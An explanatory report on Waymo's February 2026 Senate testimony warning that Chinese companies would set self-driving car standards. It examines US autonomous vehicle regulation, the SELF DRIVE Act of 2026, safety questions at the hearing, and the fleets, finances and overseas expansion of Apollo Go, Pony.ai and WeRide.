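# Waymo's February 2026 warning to the US Senate about Chinese self-driving car companies

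## Who makes the rules for self-driving cars in the United States

On 4 February 2026, Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer of the self-driving car company Waymo, told the US Senate Commerce Committee that Chinese companies would set the world's standards for self-driving cars if Congress did not pass a national law on them. The United States had no such law at the time. A federal agency worked under a sixty-year-old statute about cars in general, and each state had its own laws about who could drive what on which roads. It is hard to judge Peña's warning without knowing how the federal and state rules work together.

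Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google and now runs robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Peña (2026) states in *Written Testimony* that, at the time of the hearing, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami.

Waymo's cars are autonomous vehicles (AVs) in the strict sense, which excludes most of what drivers call self-driving. The industry grades automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car can steer, brake and accelerate but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over on request. At Level 4, where Waymo operates, nobody needs to supervise as long as the car stays within the streets,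 weather and hours it was designed for. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, and nobody sells one. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (Farrah, 2026), written for the same hearing on behalf of Waymo's trade group, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, uses "autonomous vehicle" only for Levels 4 and 5.

### Federal rules for the car, state rules for the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal vehicle safety standards, which are binding rules on design and equipment, from brake hoses to airbags. States license drivers, make and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and regulate insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes this division as it stood in March 2026. The division is easy to apply to an ordinary car, because the federal government regulates the vehicle and the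 state regulates the person driving it. An automated driving system fits both categories, because its hardware and software are part of the vehicle and also do the driving.

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA acts afterwards, by investigating defects and ordering recalls. Farrah told the senators that AVs come under the same self-certification and recall rules as any other car. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas in which its cars had trouble changing lanes and responding to obstacles.

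NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated driving system drives. Its brake standard, for example, sets the distance within which a car must stop but does not cover whether the car brakes at the right moment. NHTSA treats that as a separate question about the driving system, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state and local rules on the same matter. The existing vehicle safety statute contains a preemption clause. Where a federal standard is in force, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. Because no federal standard covers automated driving as such, the clause does little to limit state rules on it, and states have made their own.

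Farrah counted 26 states with statutes that authorize Level 4 or 5 vehicles on their roads, including Texas, Nevada and Pennsylvania. The Congressional Research Service counts 43, but it includes legislation of any kind related to autonomous vehicles. Some states require permits or set testing mandates, some allow tests and pilot programs but not full commercial service, and others require a driver behind the wheel.

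California and Texas are the states usually compared. Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* that some companies have favoured California for the certainty they believe it offers, others have favoured Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has done both. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, credited his state's clear policies with enabling innovation. But the committee's hearing notice, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), described state law as a whole as a "patchwork" that had slowed the adoption of AVs.

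Smith pointed out that states can also order a vehicle off the road when it or its driver is unsafe. NHTSA does not exercise this power over individual cars in everyday use.

### Cars without steering wheels

NHTSA wrote most of its standards for cars with a human driver, so a car without manual controls conflicts with them on ordinary details. One standard requires the driver to be able to see which gear the car is in. Two more cover defrosting, wiping and washing the windshield so that the driver can see out. Another requires the tyre information label to be on the "driver's side", which a car with no driver's position doesn't have. The brake standard requires a control that a person can work by hand or foot.

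NHTSA adapted its crashworthiness standards to automated vehicles in 2022. Between March and June 2026, it proposed changes to each of the five standards just described, for vehicles without manual controls, but it had not finalized any of them by the end of June.

A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals needs no federal exemption, only a state that will let it operate. Most Level 4 services have kept these controls. The federal rules are harder to meet for vehicles designed from the start to have no driver.

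The maker of such a vehicle must apply to NHTSA for an exemption from each standard it does not meet. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) sets out the route designed for commercial use, which requires the maker to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest. It can attach operating conditions, which apply to each vehicle for the rest of its life.

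A successful applicant may then produce up to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in all, before it has to apply again. The statute sets this limit, called the exemption cap, so NHTSA cannot raise it, though it can speed up its reviews, as it promised to do in June 2025. In a letter of 22 July 2026, quoted by another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps".

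Few companies have come near the cap. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one exemption of this type for an automated vehicle, a low-speed delivery vehicle made by Nuro. The robotaxi company Zoox applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA had not decided by late June 2026. A separate exemption programme already allowed Zoox to run its vehicles on public roads, but not to charge for rides. So far the slow process has held companies back at least as much as the cap has.

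### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Members of the House of Representatives had introduced national AV bills since 2017, but none had become law. In January 2026, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Latta introduced a revised version as H.R. 7390 on 5 February, the day after the Senate hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers Levels 3 to 5, including some cars that still need a person ready to take over.

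Both versions centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aerospace, nuclear power and rail already use safety cases. The bill would bar companies from selling or importing an automated driving system without one. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system can handle, the analysis of hazards and the maker's own criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeying local traffic law and coming to a safe stop when something fails. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard.

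The company would keep this safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. Nobody in government would have to read it before the cars went into service. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to this at a House hearing in January, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Brooks is right that the text does not require companies to submit safety cases routinely.

The competencies also pose a legal difficulty, because federal safety standards must be "stated in objective terms" and courts enforce that strictly. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, noted that the competencies rest on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", on which a regulator and a manufacturer could reasonably disagree. The introduced version dropped a paragraph and renumbered the rest, but its references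 to the competencies still use the old number, which is now the number of a paragraph about a report to Congress.

Both texts would also create a national repository of data on serious AV crashes, replacing the crash reports NHTSA has collected under a 2021 order. Companies would report their mileage every quarter, so outsiders could calculate crash rates.

The two versions largely agree on manual controls. Federal standards could no longer require a vehicle built to drive itself to have equipment that only a human driver would use, provided that passengers could tell the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. The bill keeps the cap of 2,500, while a separate draft from Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would have raised it to 90,000. The cap would matter less in practice, though, because a manufacturer that no longer has to fit a steering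 wheel has much less need for an exemption. The bill would also let NHTSA authorize limited commercial service with non-complying vehicles as part of a test programme.

The main differences between the two versions are these:

| Subject | Draft of 5 January | Bill of 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must support | That the system "meets the needs for motor vehicle safety" | That it "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury" |
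| Safety management and monitoring in service | Optional contents of the safety case | Omitted |
| Crashes to report | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, towing, or a police report | The same, without the police report |
| Deadline for reports | 20 days after the crash or 7 after notice, whichever is later | 30 days or 10 |
| Whether the car was outside its design conditions | Part of the report | Omitted |
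| Quarterly mileage reports | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Five years |
| Disabling manual controls while the system drives | Allowed if a person could rapidly regain control | Allowed without that condition |
| Powers expressly left to states | No list | Traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, consumer protection, environmental law |

Each change to the reporting rules made them less demanding for companies. The list of state powers, by contrast, was a concession to states, and it softened what is probably the most contested part of the bill, its limits on states. Under both versions, a state could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle, or its introduction into interstate commerce, once the maker had developed a safety case. It also could not require its own reports of the crashes covered by the national repository. Injured people could still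 sue under ordinary liability law.

The draft's effect on state rules is uncertain. Sidley expected it to override much existing state regulation, but thought states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, including by revoking an operating licence. The list added in February does not settle the question, because it does not include permits to run a driverless service. Smith told the senators that the effect of every preemption clause he had read had been unclear to him, and he predicted years of litigation over what states could still do.

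The bill's provision on connected vehicle security does little, given how much the argument for a national law had come to rest on China. The Commerce Department already has a rule barring certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware from cars sold in the United States. Both versions of the bill would require the department to review within a year how that rule was working and then brief four committees of Congress, but neither adds a restriction. The January draft defined "foreign adversary", but none of its operative provisions used the term, and the definition was gone by February.

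### Why the industry looked to the highway bill

Peña and Farrah both asked the committee to put a national framework, the industry's name for a federal AV law, into the surface transportation bill. This multi-year law funds roads and transit. Congress could ignore a separate AV bill, as it had before, but it had to act on highway funding because the existing authority was due to end on 30 September 2026. Earlier surface transportation laws, passed in 2015 and 2021, also had sections related to automated vehicles. These dealt mostly with studies and grants, but the 2015 law also let qualifying manufacturers test vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards, as Farrah noted.

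Guthrie called the deadline "a time limit we're trying to meet" in February, but conceded that the AV bill needed more work. House procedure complicated the plan further, because the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee writes the highway bill while Energy and Commerce oversees NHTSA, so someone would have to combine their work. The Senate committee was also divided on the plan. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that Cruz wanted AV language in the surface transportation bill. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the country needed a strong federal approach but thought this was the wrong bill for it.

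## What Waymo told the Senate

Peña's warning about China takes up three paragraphs of a six-page written statement. Most of the rest concerns safety. Peña wrote that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. By Waymo's analysis, human drivers covering the same distance on similar roads in the same cities would have had ten times as many crashes causing serious injury or worse. He also described how Waymo decides that a new service or software update is safe enough to release, and how the cars help people who cannot drive. The paragraphs on China come next, under the heading "Strategic Imperative: Winning the Global AV Race", just before Waymo's requests to Congress.

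### The argument in steps

Set out in order, Peña's argument runs as follows:

1. American and Chinese companies are in a race for the future of autonomous driving, an industry he valued at a trillion dollars and ranked with aviation and space travel in strategic importance.
2. Chinese companies are growing fast with heavy state support, and they operate the largest AV fleets in the world after Waymo's.
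3. The leading Chinese start-ups have already tested on American roads. They are now using what they learned to expand into Europe, the Middle East and Asia, in some cases with American partners.
4. The United States has no national framework for AVs.
5. Chinese companies will therefore "fill the gap" and set safety and technical standards for the rest of the world.
6. Congress should therefore pass a national framework, and should do so in the surface transportation bill.

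Anyone can check Peña's factual claims about Chinese fleets, state support and expansion, but he gave no source for anything he wrote about China. For the expansion abroad, he cited only "reports" that Waymo had seen. Elsewhere in the statement, he linked to published work on jobs and on Waymo's crash record. He also conceded that Waymo was still ahead. Waymo had built that lead without a national law.

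Peña did not explain how the lack of an American law would lead to Chinese control of standards, and this is the weak point in the argument. The phrase "safety and technical standards" also covers two different things. A company can set a technical standard by selling so much of a product that other companies build theirs to match. A safety standard, in the sense of a rule about which cars may use the road, comes from a government. Waymo has the largest self-driving fleet in the United States and still cannot write such a rule there. For Chinese companies to set safety rules in other countries, governments there would have to adopt the companies' practices as rules or copy rules from Beijing.

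Peña's account of Waymo's safety work also shows that the company was following standards from other sources while Congress had passed none. Waymo had recently hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to audit its safety case programme against an industry group's best practices and ISO 15026, a set of standards from an international body.

### A warning about other countries' roads

A few lines after "fill the gap," Peña ruled out the possibility that Chinese robotaxis would move into American cities. He wrote that Waymo supports the Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule, which he described as banning Chinese AV software in the United States from 2026. If the ban holds, Chinese driving systems cannot compete with Waymo's on American streets, whether or not Congress passes an AV law.

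The warning must therefore be about foreign markets. Peña wrote that the race would come down to whether Chinese or American companies "will drive the rest of the world". Waymo had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the company had announced $16 billion in new funding days before the hearing and was expanding its service globally.

This makes the argument harder to support, because Congress writes rules for American roads and the danger Peña described is on foreign ones. An American law could still matter abroad if foreign governments copied it, or if it helped American companies grow at home until they had the money and experience to win business overseas. Peña hinted at both possibilities. He hoped American safety and innovation would become "the gold standard" around the world, and he expected greater legal certainty to "unlock even more investment".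 But he didn't name any country that was waiting for an American law or likely to follow one.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, and Cruz raised the possibility that AVs could collect data for China as they drove on American roads, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. That risk is a reason to keep Chinese systems out of American cars, but it has little to do with who sets standards in other countries.

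### What Waymo asked for

Peña listed four priorities for the law. Three match the core of the SELF DRIVE Act: a mandatory safety case, a national repository of crash and mileage data, and an end to the requirement that vehicles designed to drive themselves have steering wheels and pedals. The fourth was the AV Accessibility Act, to make sure people with disabilities can use the technology.

None of the four mentions China. The safety case requirement is the most relevant to the warning about standards, since it would give the United States a written rule that other governments could adopt. It would also require every company to do something Waymo already does. Before Waymo removes the human driver in a new place, its staff assess the system by 12 methods, each with its own pass criteria. A committee of senior managers reviews the results and makes a recommendation, then a board made up of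 the chief product officer, one of the co-chief executives and Peña decides. A law built around safety cases would therefore require little extra work from Waymo, but might require much more from less prepared rivals. That does not make it a bad law, but it would give Waymo a reason to want it even if no Chinese company made robotaxis.

The request about manual controls is less directly related to competition. Granting it would let American companies build purpose-designed robotaxis without first seeking exemptions. That might also help them abroad if it made the vehicles cheaper or quicker to produce, though Peña did not make this argument. He presented the data repository as a service to state regulators and the public. Good crash data might help an American company persuade a foreign regulator, but Waymo already publishes its own. The accessibility request has no evident connection to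 China.

Nothing on the list deals directly with foreign markets. For example, Peña did not ask the government to negotiate with foreign regulators about approving American AVs, or to respond to the Chinese state support he had complained about.

Peña also did not explicitly ask Congress to override state laws. This is odd, because he blamed a "fragmented landscape of state regulations" for creating uncertainty and slowing investment, and that was his main reason for thinking a national law would help American companies win. Of his requests, only the repository was meant to replace a state-by-state system, and only for data reporting. A federal safety case requirement added on top of existing state permits would leave most of the fragmentation in place. How much Waymo's requests would help it compete therefore depends heavily on whether Congress also overrides state laws.

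### The spoken version

Witnesses at Senate hearings submit a long written statement and then read a short one aloud. In his spoken statement, Peña cut the argument about China to a few sentences, leaving out the state support, the fleets, the tests on American roads, the expansion abroad and the ban on Chinese software. He told the senators that Waymo was "locked in a race with Chinese companies" and that, if those companies win, they "will set the technical standards for the rest of the world." He continued, "To win, the US needs a predictable, durable national regulatory framework" (*Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, 2026).

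The Washington Times attached "to win" to the end of the sentence about standards, which obscures why Chinese companies would set them. In the spoken version, they set the standards because they have won the race, which the law is meant to prevent, whereas in the written warning they set them because the United States has failed to pass a law.

Waymo's written and spoken testimony make different claims. Suppose Congress passes a strict autonomous vehicle law, but Chinese companies still win most of the robotaxi business outside the United States because their cars are cheaper. According to the written testimony, the law would leave no gap for those companies to fill. But the spoken testimony implies that the law would have failed, because the Chinese companies would have won the race and would set the standards anyway.

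Waymo's written and spoken warnings would lead to different conclusions if Congress passed nothing and Waymo still won most of the foreign business. The written warning implies that China would set the standards, because the gap would remain, while the spoken one implies that China would have lost and could not set them. Peña would presumably reply that Waymo could not win that business without the law, since he said the United States needs it to win, but that claim needs its own evidence.

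The two versions therefore need different evidence. To support the written version, Waymo would have to show that foreign governments look to American legislation when they write their own rules, and that they turn to Chinese companies when they find none. The spoken version depends on whether the companies with the most business abroad end up shaping the standards, and whether a US law would help American companies get that business.

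The spoken version is easier to defend because a company that dominates a market does have some influence over how the technology develops. Peña also dropped the word "safety" when he spoke, and claimed only that the winner would set technical standards, which companies can do. But the spoken argument depends on a national law affecting sales abroad. If the law would make little difference to sales in Europe or the Middle East, the argument gives Congress no reason to act, even if the race is real.

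Peña's views were the same in his written statement and his spoken testimony. Near the end of the written statement, he also argued that the country needs a national framework "to win the global AV race". Waymo used both arguments without distinguishing between them.

Later in the hearing, senators asked what would happen if China won. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Senators grill Waymo and Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China* that officials from Waymo and Tesla agreed the United States risked being overtaken without a national framework. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked about the economic benefits of outcompeting China, and Tesla's witness cited local jobs in service and operations, according to the Eno Center's summary. Neither account includes an explanation from Peña of how Chinese companies would come to set other countries' standards.

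Waymo did not mention China in the short public notice it posted on its website that day. It said it would testify about safety and about national rules for a "competitive future for American transportation" (Waymo, 2026).

### How Cruz and Peters used the theme

Cruz, the committee's chairman, already saw the subject as Peña did. When he announced the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee described a "race with China to lead the future of transportation technology" and concluded that the federal government must set a national safety standard.

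Cruz raised China again in his opening remarks. His prepared text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. He argued that if Congress failed to act, it would not stop innovation but "simply push it elsewhere", and that China was "moving aggressively" to put autonomous transport on the road at scale. He added that Americans had developed the technology and that it "should be governed by American safety standards".

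Cruz feared that companies would develop and deploy AVs in other countries if American law made it too difficult at home. Peña did not predict that Waymo would do so. He told the committee that Waymo designs and manufactures its driving system in Silicon Valley, fits it to cars in Arizona and was preparing to serve many more American cities. Slow legislation might delay that expansion, but Waymo would be giving up its main business if it left the United States.

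Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, came closer to Peña's point about standards. He said that China was "investing heavily in dominating the autonomous vehicle market" and that Congress had to make sure "American innovation, and American standards, lead the way on the world stage" (Office of Senator Gary Peters, *Peters Calls for Commerce Committee to Take Bipartisan Action on Autonomous Vehicles*). Like Cruz, Peters wanted AV legislation in the surface transportation bill, so Waymo's plan had support from both parties.

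The two senators wanted slightly different things from it, though. Peters also wanted to protect Michigan's car industry, and said that the vehicles and their sensors, as well as the software, should be made in America. None of Waymo's four requests would help with that, and Peters pressed Peña on the cars Waymo was importing from China. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, was blunter about the imports and told Peña that Waymo seemed to be "getting in bed with China".

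### The questions about safety

Much of the hearing was about whether Waymo's cars were safe enough, which also affects Peña's hope that other countries would follow American practice. In Austin, Waymo's robotaxis had failed to yield to school buses more than two dozen times, according to Medill on the Hill (2026). Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but the violations continued, and in January the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry, according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. Peña replied that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. He said Waymo was working with the Austin school district to collect data on the buses' different lighting patterns.

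Cruz also asked about a Waymo car that had struck a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, shortly before the hearing. The girl had come out from behind a parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before it hit her. She suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Peña said that the car had responded faster than Waymo's models of an attentive human driver would have, and had therefore reduced the harm. Waymo's comparison began when the girl appeared, so it does not show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly past a school.

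Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about the remote assistants who advise Waymo's cars in situations the cars cannot resolve. Peña said that these workers give guidance and do not drive the cars. He acknowledged that some of them were in the Philippines but could not say what proportion. Markey objected that they might not hold American driving licences and that the arrangement exposed the cars to cyberattack. He also accused Waymo of trying to replace American taxi drivers and then "shipping those jobs overseas". The charge was awkward for Waymo, which had just presented itself as a national champion. Markey wanted companies to disclose more about their operations before Congress gave them a federal framework.

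## How large the Chinese robotaxi companies are and where they operate

Peña did not name any Chinese company in his testimony, but three fit his description. Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, the company behind China's best-known search engine. Pony.ai and WeRide, both listed in New York and Hong Kong, develop automated driving systems for robotaxis and other vehicles. All three expanded during 2026, though Apollo Go lost Wuhan, its largest driverless market, for four months.

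### Fleets and rides

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (Pony AI, 2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, according to its third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (WeRide, 2026). Baidu's headline figures for Apollo Go are distance and number of cities. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, put these at about 34 million kilometres for the third quarter and 30 cities by October.

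Peña gave Waymo's rides and miles but not the number of its cars. In December 2025, shortly before the hearing, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to change how they behaved around stopped school buses. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June.

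The table shows the nearest equivalents for the four companies. A dash means that there is no comparable company-wide figure.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 3,067 recalled (Dec 2025) | — | 2,768 (30 Sept 2026) | Over 2,300 (31 Oct 2026) |
| Rides | Over 400,000 a week (Feb 2026); over 500,000 (Nov 2026) | 3.1 million driverless rides in Q3 2025, about 240,000 a week | — | 21 a day per car in China (Q3 2026) |
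| Total distance | Nearly 200 million miles (Feb 2026); over 270 million (June 2026) | Over 240 million miles, some with safety drivers (31 Oct 2026) | — | — |
| Places | Six US metropolitan areas with paid driverless service (Feb 2026) | 30 cities, apparently including test sites (Oct 2026) | Target of 20 cities by the end of 2026 | 13 countries, counting all types of vehicle (Nov 2026) |
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | $44.6 million, about $18 million from robotaxis | $48.0 million, about $15 million from robotaxis |

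All of Waymo's rides and miles were driven with nobody behind the wheel, while Apollo Go's distance includes years of tests with safety drivers. About 240 million of the 350 million kilometres Apollo Go's cars had driven by mid-2026 were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But nearly all of its recent driving has been driverless. It had removed safety drivers from all its services in mainland China by October 2025, according to a copy of Baidu's results on Earnings Whispers, and its driverless total has since risen almost as fast as its overall total. The ride count in the table, from China Daily, covers only driverless rides, but it is a year old.

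Baidu's count of 30 cities is a looser measure than Waymo's count of six metropolitan areas. Baidu reports progress in markets including London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go was still testing. WeRide's published fleet total of about 4,100 looks larger than Waymo's, but it includes buses, street sweepers and other vehicles.

A count of robotaxis may include many that carry few paying passengers. WeRide's cars in China averaged 21 rides each per day in the third quarter. At that rate, a thousand cars charging just 10 yuan a ride would have taken in about 19 million yuan over the quarter. WeRide's robotaxi revenue in China was only around 10 million yuan, although it had some 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, presumably most of them in China. Partner companies may have kept much of the fare money, rides may have been very cheap, or many of the cars may not have been in regular service.

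Peña's claim that Chinese companies had the largest fleets after Waymo's was probably right in February. Pony.ai and WeRide were still building up their fleets, and even in the autumn each had fewer cars than the number Waymo had recalled the previous December. Apollo Go provided 240,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, far fewer than Waymo's 400,000. Among the American companies that might have ranked second, Zoox could not yet charge for rides and Tesla's service was small.

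The claim probably still holds in December 2026. Pony.ai's year-end target is higher than Waymo's last known count, but Waymo's fleet has presumably grown, since the company gives at least a quarter more rides than in February. An American rival would need nearly 3,000 robotaxis to displace Pony.ai. Waymo's lead is wider in distance driven. Its cars drove about 14 million miles a month between February and June, while Apollo Go's drove about 7 million a month in the third quarter.

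Peña was comparing companies, but he also described the race as one between countries. China may already have more robotaxis than the United States. Pony.ai and WeRide together had more than 5,000 by the autumn, not counting Apollo Go's fleet.

### Revenue and losses

The Chinese companies are growing fast but losing money. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose 165% in a year, and the part from passenger fares rose almost 400%. But the company also sells robotaxis to partners, who operate them and pay for the driving technology. Product sales, mainly of these vehicles, made up 47% of Pony.ai's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 39% a year earlier, according to *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. If the partners cannot find enough passengers, they will have little reason to order more cars.

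Pony.ai reports that its newest robotaxis cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. That calculation leaves out research at headquarters and the cost of starting up in new cities and countries. With all costs included, the company had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter. Insuring one of its robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

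WeRide lost 310 million yuan, or about $46 million, in the same quarter. It spent 1.45 yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). Its finance chief said the company had enough cash for more than four years. Investors seemed less confident, and its American shares fell 7%, 11% and 9% on three consecutive days in November.

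WeRide had about $700 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Waymo's $16 billion funding round was more than 20 times that amount.

### What state support consists of

Peña did not say what the "heavy state support" for Chinese companies was or how much it was worth. Some of it is regulatory. In 2026, for example, Shenzhen revised its road-test rules to sort roads into tiers and encourage tests of fully driverless cars. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) describes the city as a frontier for this kind of policy. A company with a cooperative city government can put cars on the road early and add districts as the cars improve.

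Robotaxi companies also work with state-owned businesses. Pony.ai developed two of its three current robotaxi models with BAIC and GAC, carmakers owned by local governments, and the third with Toyota. Its self-driving trucks carried goods for Sinotrans, a state-owned logistics company, and its trucking work helped it survive until it could expand its robotaxi business. Between 2022 and 2024, Pony.ai's annual revenue from trucks rose from $22.4 million to $40.4 million, while its revenue from robotaxis fell from $9.0 million to $7.3 million.

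This help is real, though its value is hard to estimate, and it did not stop WeRide's equity, the value left for its owners after debts, from falling by almost a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. Waymo also depends on permission from state governments and has a very rich parent company, Alphabet. The Chinese system is most distinctive in how much the national government controls the pace of expansion, and in 2026 the government used that control to slow the industry down.

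### The failure in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads, some of them on busy ring roads. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. The cars responded by stopping where they were, a standard safety procedure. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu.

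The emergency equipment did not work reliably either. One passenger reached an employee within seconds of pressing the SOS button. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another told reporters that the system kept hanging up and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

Apollo Go suspended its service in the city the next day. In April, Bloomberg reported that China's national government had stopped issuing permits for Level 4 vehicles (carried in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). It also reported that three agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to conduct reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News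 reports*. No American agency issues robotaxi permits for the whole country, so none could have frozen the industry's growth this way.

By July, some cities had resumed issuing permits after a safety review, and the driving-software company Momenta had received one of the first, in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. In October, the carmaker Xpeng gained permission to carry paying passengers in trial robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

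Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only to outlying districts with easier roads. Users in one of these districts waited a long time without finding a car. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not published the cause of the failure or the changes it had made. The effect is visible in Apollo Go's distance figures, which show that its cars drove slightly less in the third quarter of 2026 than in an average quarter over the previous year, even though the service had reached more cities.

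Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and some of its cars stopped in the street. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) describes that episode as less dramatic. The Wuhan failure makes it harder to argue that Chinese companies are free to expand while American ones wait for legislation, but it does not show that Chinese driving systems are generally less safe than Waymo's.

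### Tests on American roads

Chinese companies did test on American roads, as Peña said, but it is less clear how much the lessons from that testing helped them expand abroad. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai to test cars without a safety driver. The department suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit that November, after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont.

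The tests were small by current standards. Baidu reported 108,300 miles of testing in California for 2019. Apollo Go's cars covered more than twice that distance every day in the third quarter of 2026, almost all of it in China. The early miles may still have been valuable, because a developer learns a lot from a system's first mistakes, and Pony.ai had engineers in both countries. But Chinese companies have driven far more at home, so the mileage doesn't support the idea that they are exporting mainly what they learned in America.

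### Where they operate abroad

Peña was on firmer ground when he warned about expansion overseas. This is where the three companies had got to by the autumn of 2026:

| Place | Company | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Apollo Go | Paid driverless service |
| Abu Dhabi and Dubai | WeRide | Public service, with driverless cars on Uber |
| Singapore | WeRide | Public service |
| Canton of Zurich | WeRide | Public robotaxi service; a driverless bus at the airport |
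| Zagreb | Pony.ai | Commercial service since April; driverless trial for invited passengers since September |
| Madrid | WeRide | Licensed for tests; service planned by the end of 2026 |
| London | Apollo Go | Tests with safety staff; public rides planned for 2027 |
| Manchester | Pony.ai | Road tests |
| Switzerland | Apollo Go | Road tests with PostBus, a public transport company |
| Kazakhstan | Pony.ai | Memorandum to explore a service |

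The Gulf is the only foreign region where Chinese companies run driverless robotaxis on a large scale. WeRide had about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East by the end of October, up from about 400 three months earlier. More than 90% of its robotaxi revenue came from outside China. Apollo Go doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter and had already received a permit for paid driverless service in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

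The Chinese companies are at an earlier stage in Europe. Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb had driven more than 200,000 kilometres and given several thousand rides by the end of October, fewer than Waymo gives in a morning. In Madrid, WeRide won Spain's first licence for a Level 4 passenger car in September and was beginning to map the area. Apollo Go's London tests began on 28 July in the borough of Brent. Lyft and Baidu hope to take the safety staff out of the cars in 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

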